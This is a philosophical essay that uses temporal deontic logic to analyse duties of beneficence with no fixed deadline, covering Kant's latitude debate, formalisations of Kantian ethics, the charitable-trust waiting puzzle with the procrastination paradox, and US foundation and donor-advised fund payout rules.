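Once we put the obligation operator in front, there are two ways to understand an unnamed limit:

- for some k, O G (need → F≤k help)
- O (for some k, G (need → F≤k help))

The upper line means that there is a particular limit on waiting that Vera ought to observe, even if nobody knows which day it falls on. This resembles the unknown n in Broersen's "too late". The lower line means only that Vera ought to have a limit, and any number will do.

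Many people would find the lower line attractive as an account of beneficence because it leaves the decision to the helper. If she has to commit herself in advance, there can also be a definite day on which she breaches her duty. Alur and Henzinger similarly prove that a program terminates by adding a whole-number variable for the longest permitted postponement, without specifying its initial value. If Vera writes down 30 and gives the paper to her neighbour, her duty from then on is G (need → F≤30 help), and the neighbour can tell when she breaks it.

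She must not be able to raise the number later, or she could again claim a larger limit after each delay. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's rule that every chain of postponements must be finite would not prevent this. A teacher could postpone the end of break once on Monday, twice on Tuesday, three times on Wednesday and so on, and still comply with the rule. The prompt version of their rule would set a single limit on the number of postponements in every chain.

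Letting Vera pick k may give her the wrong sort of choice, even if she can't change the number afterwards. Hill and Salam describe latitude to choose which occasions to pass over. Picking k lets her decide how much the duty demands of her, and a large enough k reduces those demands to almost nothing. Schroeder's objection to duties without a definite lower limit then applies.

Emergencies are another reason not to leave the choice of k to Vera. Kupferman and colleagues use one k for every prompt operator in a formula, so a limit long enough for sheds would also apply to drowning children. An older logic by Rajeev Alur and others, of which theirs is a special case, allows a different variable for each operator, so Vera could have one limit for sheds and another for drowning children. But if she chooses both, the limit for drowning children may still be too long to save anybody. The upper bound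 on k therefore has to depend on how urgent the need is, with zero days for the child and perhaps several months for the shed. Vera can then commit to any limit within that bound and still choose the day she helps.

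## Kant's duty of beneficence and the programs that formalise it

The formulas for repeated help still concern only what Vera does and when, but Kant's duty of beneficence requires her to make other people's happiness one of her own ends (6:388), as long as what they want is permissible. Kant writes that the law "holds only for maxims, not for specific actions" (6:393). A *maxim* is the principle on which someone acts, such as "I will help people in need when I can". A rule that Vera must help every 30 days is a rule for actions. Whether such a rule could follow from Kant's duty depends on how often the duty lets her pass up a chance to help, and Kant's readers disagree about that.

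### May Vera go fishing on Tuesday?

Suppose Vera could help somebody but would rather go fishing. On the *latitudinal* reading of Kant, she may sometimes pass up such a chance for something of no moral importance. On the *rigorist* reading, she must help unless another duty excuses her or helping is impossible. Galvin defends the latitudinal reading against two recent rigorists, Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld.

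Timmermann holds that moral value silences every other kind of value, so if Vera can help, her wish to go fishing counts for nothing. Kleingeld holds that Vera may refrain from helping only if she has adopted a maxim of beneficence and limits it by another maxim of duty. In Kleingeld's example, a student may put off helping others while she studies for exams, because she also has a duty to develop her talents, but she should interrupt her studies to help an injured hiker. Rigorists leave some choice of means. Although "part with your money you must", as Timmermann puts it, someone who ought to give can choose between two equally effective charities.

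Kleingeld distinguishes three kinds of people who fail to help. Galvin adds people who have made helping others their end but do not act on it every time.

| Why Vera helps nobody on Tuesday | Rigorist reading | Latitudinal reading |
|---|---|---|
| She is committed to helping others but has another duty that day | permissible | permissible |
| She is committed to helping others but would rather go fishing | wrong | permissible on some occasions |
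| She has never committed herself either way | wrong | she lacks the end that the duty requires |
| She has made it a principle never to help | wrong | wrong |

Both sides appeal to 6:390, where Kant leaves open how one is to act and how much one is to do. He adds that a wide duty gives no permission to make exceptions to the maxim, "but only" a permission to limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbour in general. Rigorists take such a limit to be the only excuse for not helping, while Galvin takes it as an example of how someone can do less without giving up the maxim. On this reading, the student who studies is still committed to helping others, and so is Vera when she goes fishing.

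Galvin finds further support in the *Groundwork* (4:421), where Kant describes a perfect duty as one that allows no exception in the interest of inclination, which suggests that imperfect duties do allow some. Kant also mentions in his lectures ignoring a case of distress "that I had no obligation to relieve". On a rigorist reading, such a case could arise only if help was impossible or another duty prevented it. Galvin also argues that rigorism leaves no real latitude. If the student's duty to study outweighs her duty to help, she is obliged to study, not merely permitted to. She can choose only how to fulfil that duty, a choice that even Chisholm's debtor has.

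Another argument uses Kant's test of whether one could will a maxim as a law for everybody. A maxim of never helping fails because anyone may come to need help, and under such a law nobody would give it. Galvin applies the test to a maxim of helping sometimes but not always, and especially not when helping would be very burdensome. Under this law Vera might go without help when she needs it, but she has not willed that outcome. Galvin concludes that the maxim passes, because willing something uncertain is not willing a contradiction. But this argument may also allow a maxim of helping only once in a lifetime, since that too leaves Vera some chance of receiving help. The test therefore doesn't clearly set a minimum amount of help that she must give.

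Galvin's last objection is that rigorist duties would take over people's lives. Timmermann answers that there are probably many situations in which nothing a person could do would count as acting on an imperfect duty. That is hard to believe, because anyone with a telephone and a bank account can usually call someone who needs help or give money.

The rigorists' best evidence is still the word "only" at 6:390. Galvin argues in a note that Kant would have written *nur* ("only") if he had been stating a necessary condition, and that the word is missing. But the German sentence Galvin quotes in a later note contains *nur*. The rigorists can also cite a draft of the same work (23:394), in which Kant writes that the law commands as much as it is possible to do under the given conditions. Galvin admits that this passage is very difficult to reconcile with the latitudinal reading, but gives it less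 weight because Kant left it out of the published book. On balance, the published remarks about latitude and the lectures favour Galvin, who does not claim to have settled the matter.

*Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (2022) tries to avoid the dispute. It describes latitude as an extra demand on judgement, because a helper has to decide whom to help and how to fit helping into a life with other duties. If three people are stranded on rocks in a rising tide and there is time to rescue only two, none of the three can claim a right to be one of the two. The article assumes without argument that the duty alone never entitles anyone to say "I've done enough for now". Vera therefore could not use that reason to justify going fishing. A defender of the latitudinal reading could accept everything except this assumption.

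### A formula for each reading

Neither side writes its view in temporal logic, but we can ask which formula would suit it. Let "chance" mean that Vera could help somebody today, and "other" that she is carrying out another duty. A rigorist could then write

G O (chance → (help ∨ other))

On every day when Vera can help somebody, she ought either to help or to do something else that duty requires. If she goes fishing on Tuesday instead, she breaches the duty that day.

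The formula doesn't require Vera to mend the roof on Monday. According to Timmermann, our freedom depends on "the equivalence of means to a morally necessary end". A repair on Friday would keep out Friday night's rain just as well as one on Monday, so Vera may choose Friday, but only if she spends every day until then helping other people or carrying out other duties.

The latitudinal reading needs a formula that allows days without helping, such as the sliding limit G F≤k help. Kant's remark that no specific limits can be assigned counts against any particular k, so again nobody has named the limit. Galvin thinks that one can do too little, and gives the example of Elon Musk sending Oxfam a $5 cheque. But the formula specifies only how often someone must help, not how much. If any donation counts as help, Musk could satisfy G F≤29 help by giving $5 every 30 days.

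The two readings also differ on when a person goes wrong. Galvin points out that Kant speaks of vice only when someone makes it a principle not to fulfil such duties. If Vera adopts that principle on a Wednesday, she goes wrong that day, but no record of her acts would show it. She might even spend the day working on a neighbour's roof because she had already promised to.

### Two helpers with the same diary

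Suppose Otto lives in Vera's street and helps the neighbours on the same days and in the same ways as she does. Vera helps because she wants them to be well, while Otto wants a seat on the residents' committee and doesn't care how they are.

No formula about acts and dates can distinguish Otto from Vera. If the two diaries match on need, rain and help for every day, every formula built with X, F, G and U has the same truth value for both. Adding O makes no difference as long as the same histories are ideal for each of them.

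A formula about what each of them *would* do seems more promising but still can't always distinguish them. Otto might stop helping if the street abolished its committee. But if he would find some advantage in helping whatever happened, even their policies would agree, and they would differ only in why they help.

According to Portmore's *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties*, this difference decides whether they fulfil their imperfect duty, because fulfilling it consists in forming certain attitudes, including plans and policies. A policy is an intention for a kind of occasion that may recur, such as fastening one's seat belt whenever one drives. Otto may well help often enough to fulfil the perfect duty that Portmore derives from the imperfect one, but he still violates the imperfect duty because helping those in need is not one of his ends. Portmore reaches a similar verdict on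 Mr Scrooge, a selfish miser who once does more than the occasion requires but lacks the right attitudes.

We could add a statement "cares" to the logic and write the duty as G O cares. Vera would then be obliged to keep "cares" true, and would breach the duty on the first day she stopped caring. She could go fishing and still care, so she would also have some freedom over when to help. But such a breach is hard to date. Portmore quotes Thomas Hill's observation that people seldom adopt ends deliberately, and Andrews Reath's that they more often "fall into" them. Otto could also hide his indifference.

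Schroeder sees an advantage in accounts of this kind, which is that they apply even to the very poor. We can ask whether someone with nothing to give has made it her end to help when she is able, whereas a rule about giving has nothing to assess. Schroeder's objection is that maxims and dispositions only move the problem elsewhere, because they too need definite content. For example, spending every Sunday helping the poor is a different maxim from spending one day each week helping them. If weeks start on Monday, the difference is

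- G (Sunday → help)
- G (Monday → F≤6 help)

The upper maxim fixes the day, while the lower one lets Vera choose it. The maxim must also require her to save a drowning child every time but let her pass up some chances to give to charity. Temporal formulas are therefore still useful when we move from acts to attitudes, because they can describe what a maxim commits her to, although they cannot show that she has adopted it.

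### A duty for the whole street

Schroeder proposes instead that groups hold the duty of beneficence. Jonathan Cohen and Liam Murphy had made similar proposals, in which each member has to do only a share of what the group owes. Schroeder tests their proposals on a case in which Megan and Nick walk past a pond where two children are drowning. Megan saves one child and Nick walks on. On Cohen's and Murphy's accounts, Megan has done her share and may leave the second child to drown. Cohen and Murphy both accept this result, apparently with reluctance.

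Schroeder replies that a group with a duty needs a plan, and a back-up plan in case some members don't do their part. The group has to choose these plans through some process, because its members' opinions alone don't give it a plan. Even if each member's judgements are consistent, majority votes can commit the group to "one of these three measures" while rejecting all three. If the group hasn't gone through such a process, there may be no fact about what each member owes. At the pond this doesn't matter, because the only reasonable back-up plan is for Megan to save the second child. Famine relief has many reasonable back-up plans, including taxes, incentives and larger gifts from those who already give. Only some of these would cost Megan a great deal, so she need not give away every spare dollar.

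In effect, Megan owes whatever all the reasonable plans require of her. This resembles the usual definition of O, with plans in place of ideal histories. In the roof example, suppose the residents of the street together ought to get the roof mended before the rain on Friday night. On Monday, Vera isn't required to do anything in particular, because there are many reasonable ways to share out the work and some don't involve her. If everyone else has left for the weekend by Friday morning, every reasonable plan requires her to mend the roof. She loses her latitude because there are no alternatives left, so the definition doesn't need a separate rule for emergencies. If the neighbour's cousin also lives in the street and mends the roof on Wednesday, the residents have fulfilled their shared duty and nobody has to decide whether Vera complied.

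The street still needs a deadline of its own, and it has none for the shed. Schroeder adds that while a group is failing in its duty for lack of a plan, its members should try to organise it, for example by voting or protesting. This gives Vera something to do about the shed, but again no date to do it by. Schroeder also doesn't argue that any group actually has a duty of beneficence, and acknowledges that if need alone creates the duty, individuals probably have it too.

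Otto, like Vera, does whatever the street's plan requires of him. Schroeder's account explains how a duty can be exact for the street and loose for its residents, but it doesn't distinguish residents who care from those who don't.

One can reply that a rule for outward conduct need not distinguish them. A sound roof keeps the rain out whatever Otto's reasons for mending it. Neighbours and monitoring programs can check only what people do, and if Otto ever stops helping, they can detect it using a rule with a time limit. The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting that such a rule does not express Kant's duty, since Kant holds that ethics, unlike law, can prescribe only maxims. At best the rule expresses something like Portmore's derived duty to take enough of the opportunities that arise.

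### Goals and causes

A logic has to represent people's purposes to distinguish Vera from Otto. Several researchers have tried to formalise Kant's ethics in this way so that machines could judge whether actions are permissible. They start from the *categorical imperative*, Kant's basic moral principle, which he stated in several versions.

An early attempt came from Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. They chose the version that forbids treating anyone merely as a means. Their models contain no maxims. Instead, they list the possible actions, the goals of each, what causes what, and whom each action or consequence affects for better or worse. An action treats Alice as an end if some goal of the action benefits her and none harms her. Lindner and Bentzen give two readings of treating her as a means:

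- Something that the action brings about affects her and is a cause of one of its goals.
- A direct consequence of the action affects her, whether or not it serves a goal.

On either reading, an action is permissible if it treats as ends all the people it treats as means.

In their example about not helping, Alice is drowning and Bob can rescue her or refrain. Both readings permit him to refrain. The first does so because refraining has no goal in the model, so nothing can serve as a means to one. The second does so because of how the model describes the drowning. Alice drowns if there has been an accident and Bob does not *rescue* her. Refraining doesn't appear in this rule, so the model does not count it as the cause of her death. If the rule were that she drowns when there has been an accident and Bob *refrains*, the second reading would forbid him to refrain, although the situation would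 be the same.

Lindner and Bentzen get the result they want by adding a "meritorious principle", which requires the agent to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob must then rescue Alice, because refraining has no goal and so benefits nobody. But Bob also counts as a person in the model. If we give refraining the goal of keeping his suit dry, each action has a goal that benefits one person, and on the first reading he may choose either, which is the wrong answer to Singer's pond case. When actions benefit different numbers of people, the principle is close to rigorism, because it leaves a choice only between actions that benefit equally many.

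The model does distinguish Vera from Otto, but the result is awkward. In another of the paper's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. This is impermissible under the model because Alice's happiness is a means to his goal but not part of it. By the same reasoning, Otto may not mend his neighbour's roof to win votes, since her comfort is only a means to his election, but he may leave the hole unrepaired.

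The model covers a single choice and does not represent time. One could list "help today" and "help tomorrow" as separate actions, but nothing in the model would make one earlier than the other.

### Maxims in a proof assistant

Kant's first version, the *Formula of Universal Law*, requires people to act only on maxims that they could will as universal laws. Lindner and Bentzen described formalising it as an open problem. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) added the formula as an axiom to an existing deontic logic and ran the result in Isabelle, a program that helps users find and check proofs. A maxim in this system consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. For example, someone short of cash falsely promises to repay a loan to get easy money. The axiom prohibits a maxim if the act would no longer achieve the goal once everybody acted on that maxim.

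With a few assumptions about trust, Isabelle proves that lying is wrong and that joking is permissible. It also proves that one may lie to a murderer who hides his intentions when he comes to the door looking for his victim. Singh does not prove anything about refusing to help.

The definitions would still affect a duty of beneficence. In Singh's system, an agent wills a maxim if she performs the act in every possible world where the circumstances hold. Suppose Vera's maxim is to help whenever somebody needs her and she is able. If she goes fishing instead of helping even once, she does not will this maxim. That suits a rigorist, but a defender of latitude would have to write the exceptions into the circumstances. Singh acknowledges the danger that people can tailor the circumstances until almost any maxim passes the test.

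The system uses a maxim's goal to check whether the maxim would still work, but its definition of willing leaves the goal out. So if Vera and Otto perform the same acts in the same circumstances, each wills the other's maxim, even if their goals differ. The logic does not order its possible worlds in time, so it cannot express waiting or a deadline.

### A proof that Karli must help someone

A more recent system does prove something about never helping. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a logic in which a maxim has the form For(act, purpose), where the act may also be an omission. An agent called Karli helps nobody, in order to have time for leisure. The proof that her maxim is impermissible runs as follows:

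1. Karli wills, as a universal law, that everyone who wants leisure helps nobody.
2. Everyone wants leisure, so in the world she wills nobody helps her.
3. Nobody can live without some help from others, so she wills a world in which she is not alive.
4. Willing anything requires being alive, so in willing her own maxim she also wills that she is alive.

The last two steps contradict each other. Olson then derives a duty:

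Obl(For(Karli helps someone, Karli has leisure))

Olson reads this as "Karli must help someone", but the formula also contains a purpose. By definition, an act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible, so the duty has the same purpose as the forbidden maxim. The formula literally means that Karli ought to help someone in order to have leisure. The rules for "For" also imply that she wants the leisure and that her helping causes it. Someone like Otto could comply if his aim was leisure, but Vera could not, because she helps for her neighbours' sake.

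The notation distinguishes Vera from Otto, since she acts on For(mend the roof, the neighbour is dry) and he acts on For(mend the roof, Otto wins a seat). But Olson derives no duty with a purpose like Vera's. In Olson's account of imperfect duties, the agent must adopt the end that her maxim contradicted, which here is being alive, whereas Kant's duty requires her to adopt the happiness of others as her end.

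Olson explains that Karli must help someone "at some point", but the logic has no operator for time. If "Karli helps nobody" means that she never helps anyone, then apart from its purpose the derived duty amounts to O F help, which would let her put off helping forever. If it means that she helps nobody today, she must help somebody today, and the same proof applies tomorrow. That would be a strict form of the rigorist reading, without its exception for other duties.

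Galvin's maxim, to help on some occasions but not all, falls between these two. The logic cannot express it directly because its variables range over objects, agents and actions but not days. Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most", which could express how often Karli helps if the logic also had a way to refer to occasions.

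## A charitable fund that can always wait

In the cases so far, waiting at best did no harm, but money can earn interest while the donor waits. Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, considers a trust whose money will go to fighting famine and poverty once the trust ends. Until then, the money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do. A donor who wants to do the most good therefore faces "an infinite series of ever-better options, but no best choice".

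### Each year better than the last

Suppose Vera puts $100,000 into a fund for people who cannot afford to repair their roofs. The fund grows by 5 per cent a year. A simple repair costs $100 now, and the price rises by 2 per cent a year. If she waits n years and then spends everything, she can pay for 1,000 × (1.05 ÷ 1.02)ⁿ repairs.

| Years of waiting | Fund | Cost of one repair | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
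| 0 | $100,000 | $100.00 | 1,000 |
| 1 | $105,000 | $102.00 | 1,029 |
| 10 | $162,889 | $121.90 | 1,336 |
| 50 | $1,146,740 | $269.16 | 4,260 |
| 100 | $13,150,126 | $724.46 | 18,151 |
| for ever | grows without limit | rises without limit | 0 |

Each year of waiting adds almost 3 per cent to the number of repairs, so whichever year Vera picks, the next would have been better. If she waits every year for that reason, she never spends the money, which is the worst outcome.

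This creates a problem for the usual definition of O, on which Vera ought to do whatever she does on all the ideal histories. Here there are no ideal histories, because for every history on which she spends the money there is a better one. Anything is then true of "all" of them, and she ought to do everything, including burning the money. One remedy is to let O p be true when there is some history such that p holds on it and on every history at least as good. This gives

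- O F spend
- for every year n, O ¬(Vera spends in year n)

Vera ought to spend the fund at some time because every history on which she spends it is better than the one on which she never does. But for each year n, she also ought not to spend it in year n, because she leaves it alone that year if she spends it in any later year, and later years are better. She can comply with the first obligation and any finite number of the others, but not with all of them. With the roof, by contrast, she ought to help at some time but was free not to help today.

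The puzzle depends on the trust having no end date and the fund growing faster than the cost of help. If the trust had to close after 50 years, the best time to spend the money would be the fiftieth year. If the cost of repairs rose 7 per cent a year, Vera would help the most people by spending at once. If the fund and the cost of repairs both grew 5 per cent a year, waiting would make no difference, as with the shed.

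Spending a little every year doesn't remove the problem. *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) describes a hypothetical foundation with $100 million, a real return of 3 per cent a year, and a treatment that costs $100 and relieves one patient's symptoms for a year. If the foundation spent only its return, it could treat 30,000 people every year for ever. If it first waited about 24 years for the endowment to double, it could treat 60,000 a year, and after roughly 24 more years it would have provided more treatments in total than if it had started at once. The same reasoning would then favour waiting for the endowment to double again.

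### Reasons to stop waiting

Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, shows why the puzzle also matters to people who don't try to maximise the good. The rule "Give when you can save a life at little cost to yourself" does not specify when to give. Suppose a donor who follows it also accepts that a gift of a fixed size to strangers should go where it will help the most. Moller thinks a Kantian would find this hard to deny, since it would be odd to choose a charity one knows to be inefficient. But because the rule leaves the donor free to choose when to give, the donor should wait if waiting lets the same gift help more people.

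Moller adds that delay can also suit the donor. Someone with a million dollars to give could buy a mansion that will rise in value, live in it for 30 years, and leave the proceeds to charity.

One reply is that the need may end. Moller hopes that within a few centuries people will prevent most deaths that are easy to prevent, which would give the fund a last useful year. Another is that a trust might never reach the people it is for, and this risk grows the longer it waits. In Vera's case, waiting another year is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the whole fund during that year is below about 2.9 per cent. If this chance rises steadily, the best year to spend is the one in which it passes that level. Vera would then have a deadline, but nobody could tell her in advance when it was, as with the n in Broersen's "too late".

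Moller also suggests that donors who dislike risk may prefer saving 100 people for certain to an even chance of saving 201. And helping people now can benefit later generations, for instance because survivors can work and support a healthier economy. Moller notes that this makes delay more harmful but does not show that the harm always exceeds the gain.

Perhaps the most natural reply is that people need help now. A family whose roof leaks this year gains nothing if other families receive 1,029 repairs next year. Moller suspects that most people resist waiting because of this sense of urgency and the cruelty of letting people die while one sits in a mansion, but answers that we often think it permissible to leave one drowning man in order to save two others down the road.

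This comparison is too favourable to waiting. The rescuer saves two people instead of one, while Vera's first year of waiting adds only 29 repairs to 1,000. The rescuer also chooses only once, whereas next year Vera will have the same reason to pass over 1,029 families for the sake of 1,060 others. If she always acts on it, she will help nobody. The later help can justify leaving people without help now only if she eventually gives it. But Moller points out that concluding that present lives matter more makes it harder to defend the claims of future generations when resources are scarce.

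Alternatively, Vera can stop looking for the best year and choose one that is good enough. If the trust deed requires the trustees to spend everything after 30 years, the fund will pay for about 2,386 repairs. She can't defend 30 years as better than 31, only as better than never, but the trustees now have a deadline they could breach. As with her holidays, she must not be able to keep changing the date. The date can also be too distant to be of much use. *Let Us Give To Future*, an essay in favour of long-term giving, mentions a thousand-year trust that a New York lawyer set up for Hartwick College in the 1930s, which matures in 2936.

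### Trusting a later self

Without a date, Vera might still be confident that she will spend the money some day. A puzzle about artificial agents shows how this confidence can mislead her. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, presents its mathematics, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a simple version. An agent wants somebody to press a button but does not care when. At every step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. Unlike Vera, it gains nothing by waiting, so it waits only if it can show that the button will still be pressed. It reasons as follows:

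1. If the agent waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or wait again.
2. It will wait again only if it has proved that it will press the button later.
3. Whatever it proves is true.
4. So in either case it will press the button, and it may wait now.

The same argument applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. The mistake is in the third line, where the agent relies on the proofs of its later self, which uses the same logical theory. According to Löb's theorem, a theory of this kind can prove "if there is a proof of p, then p is true" only if it can already prove p. If the agent's theory proves this statement for every p, it can therefore prove anything, including that the agent will press the button. The second line requires the later self to have a reason to wait, but that reason is again that a still later self will have one, and the argument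 does not require any of these selves to press the button.

Without the third line, the agent can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. This is the right result here, but Fallenstein and Soares point out that such an agent also couldn't justify harmless changes to its own program.

Giving the agent a different theory at each step doesn't avoid the difficulty. Yudkowsky reports a theorem that if each theory in an endless series proves that the next is sound, the theories are true only in *nonstandard* models, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. "The agent presses the button at some step" can be true in such a model even if the agent never presses it at any step it could reach. Vera's obligations have a similar structure, since she ought to spend the money in some year but, for each particular year, ought not to spend it then.

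One partial solution that Fallenstein and Soares discuss is a countdown. Each theory in a finite series justifies trust only in the one below it, so an agent that starts with the seventh can hand its task to a later self seven times. After that, it can no longer use this argument to justify waiting. Seven is as arbitrary as Vera's 30 years, but either limit prevents endless postponement.

Another solution lets the agent go on trusting later selves forever, but only about statements of a certain form, such as "after any number of steps, the agent has not destroyed the world". In Alpern and Schneider's terms this is a safety property, whereas "the agent will press the button" is a liveness property and does not have the required form. Fallenstein and Soares bring other goals into this form by *discounting*, or giving benefits less weight the later they come. If Vera discounted repairs by 3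 per cent a year, she would do best to spend the fund immediately. But she would then treat a family's dry house as less important merely because it comes later, which conflicts with the equal concern for present and future people that Moller assumes.

A board of trustees can make the same mistake as the agent. This year's members leave the fund unspent because they trust next year's members to care just as much about the poor. They may well be right, but next year's members will have the same reason to leave it unspent.

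### The yearly minimum for foundations

United States law limits this kind of waiting by *private foundations*, charities that usually get their money from one family or company. Under section 4942 of the tax code, which dates from the Tax Reform Act of 1969, a foundation has to spend a minimum amount every year on grants or its own charitable work. Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations* gives the usual minimum as 5 per cent of the market value of the assets the foundation does not use directly for charity. The foundation has until the end of the following tax year to spend each year's minimum.

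According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that misses the deadline owes a tax of 30 per cent of the shortfall for each year or part of a year until it makes up the difference. If it hasn't done so within 90 days of a notice from the IRS, it owes a further 100 per cent. On a shortfall of $5,000, the tax is $1,500 for each year and then another $5,000. There are exceptions, including one for foundations that fall short because of an honest mistake in valuing their assets and then correct it.

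Let paid(y) be true once the foundation has spent the minimum for year y. With the operator of 2004, the rule is

for every tax year y, O(paid(y) ≤ end of year y + 1)

The rule passes the test of free timing because the foundation can choose any day before the deadline. The IRS also lets foundations set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects, and count excess spending towards the minimum for the next five tax years. Early payments therefore count, but only for a limited time, which is one answer to the question raised by Vera's early gift to the roof fund.

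The rule also passes the test of endless postponement, because a foundation that spends nothing is in breach at the end of the following year. Paying the tax does not end the duty, since the Treasury regulation (in a copy CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026) requires the tax "in addition to, and not in lieu of" the missing distribution. The duty is therefore more like the bill with a late fee than the wedding cake, except that a foundation that keeps waiting owes more tax every year.

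Finally, the duty outlasts one act, because a new one arises every tax year.

However, a foundation can still put off spending most of its money for ever. If Vera's fund were a foundation that earned 5 per cent a year and paid out $5,000 at the end of each year, it would stay at $100,000. It would pay for 49 repairs after the first year and slightly fewer each year after that, as prices rose. If the payments continued for ever, they would cover 2,500 repairs in total. She could pay for 1,000 now, or for more than 2,500 if she waited 32 years and then spent everything. The law would require her to give something every year, but it would not settle Landesman's question of when, if ever, to spend the rest.

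### Accounts without a federal deadline

A *donor-advised fund* is an account at a public charity, known as the sponsor. The donor gives the money to the sponsor, gets the tax deduction immediately, and can recommend grants to other charities later. During the policy debates of 2021 to 2024, no federal rule set a minimum payout for individual accounts.

*New Research Suggests DAF Payout Is Worse Than We Thought*, an opinion piece from July 2021, renewed a call for Congress to require donor-advised funds to pay out at least 10 per cent a year. The Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act was before the Senate Finance Committee when DePaul University's *New data reveals the giving patterns underlying the growth of donor-advised funds* appeared, but that Congress ended in January 2023 without passing it. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *New Report*, however, describes calls for compulsory payouts by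 a fixed time as unwarranted.

Without a minimum, the most that one could write for an account is

O F grant

Even this overstates the donor's obligation, since a donor who never recommends a grant breaks no payout rule. Like O F help, the formula passes the free-timing test but fails the other two.

Sponsors can set limits of their own. According to the opinion piece, most of Michigan's community foundations require their accounts to make a grant at least once every three years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes an advocate for community foundations as saying that most will start making grants from an inactive account themselves, often after three years. If each step of time is one year, the requirement is a sliding limit:

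G F≤2 grant

This passes all three tests, although a very small grant is enough. Who has to act also matters. If the sponsor makes the grants, money reaches charities even if the donor does nothing, but the donor no longer chooses the timing.

### What the accounts pay out

Several sources bear on how many donors keep waiting. The DAF Research Collaborative's *The National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (2024) used account records and averaged each account's activity over three years because contributions and grants fluctuate. It analysed 57,539 individual accounts, while most reports rely on totals from tax forms, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Most DAF Donors Make Unrestricted Gifts* (2024). The Chronicle also summarises a study of accounts over four years and separately gives industry-wide payout rates for 2022 and 2023.

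| Data | Median payout | Average payout | Accounts with no grants or activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| National study, three years to 2022 | 9% a year | 18% a year | 22% made no grants |
| Four-year study | 11% a year | not given | 14% had no activity |
| Industry totals, 2022 and 2023 | not available from totals | 24.1% and 23.9% | not available from totals |

In the national study, the average is twice the median because some accounts pay out a very large share of their assets. Among accounts that made grants, the median was 15 per cent. The difference between 14 and 22 per cent does not show that inactivity has increased, because the studies covered different accounts and a longer period gives each account more time to make a grant.

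Many donors do not wait long. In the four-year study, 42 per cent of the accounts opened in 2017 had granted their entire opening contribution by the end of 2020, and another 22 per cent had granted at least half. Small accounts can pay out particularly quickly. In a study of 85 per cent of the donor-advised funds at Michigan's community foundations, those with less than about $15,600 paid out 46.3 per cent of their assets in 2020.

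The critics conclude in their opinion piece, from the Michigan data, that a third of accounts can give nothing each year. But an account idle in one year may have made grants the year before or may make them the year after, so a single year's record can't show whether a donor is waiting or will never give.

The industry-wide rates depend heavily on how they are calculated. The Chronicle's figures are one year's grants divided by the previous year's assets, which leaves out money that arrived during the year. Suppose an account starts with $100, receives another $60, and grants $24. By this method its payout rate is 24 per cent, but it has granted only 15 per cent of the money available. *Calculating DAF Payout and What We Learn When We Do It Correctly* finds that the industry's preferred method overstates the correct payout by more than 50 per cent. The totals also count transfers from one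 donor-advised fund to another as grants, although the money has not yet reached a working charity.

Heist and Vance-McMullen (2019), in *Understanding Donor-Advised Funds*, warn that a few large sponsors skew the totals. They also find that payout rates rose during recessions. This is some evidence that donors respond when need increases, although a payout rate can also rise because the assets have lost value.

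The median account in the national study paid out more than the 5 per cent required of foundations, even without a federal deadline. But 22 per cent of accounts made no grants in three years. A foundation subject to the minimum would normally owe tax if it did the same. A deadline would probably matter most for the accounts that made no grants.

The difference between foundations and accounts should not be attributed to the law alone, though. Someone who wants a fund to outlive them may choose a foundation, while someone who expects to give the money away within a few years may prefer an account. The percentages also measure different things, because a foundation can meet its minimum by spending on its own charitable work, whereas the figures for accounts cover grants. A fairer test would compare similar accounts at sponsors with and without a three-year rule, or accounts at the same sponsor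 before and after it adopted one.

The comparison also cannot show whether foundations treat the minimum as a maximum. The rule allows a foundation to pay out 8 per cent, but trustees may feel they have done enough at 5. Even if most foundations paid out just over 5 per cent, the rule might not be the reason. Trustees who want their foundation to last for ever, and who expect its investments to earn about 5 per cent after inflation, would choose roughly that amount anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to see what foundations do when the minimum changes.
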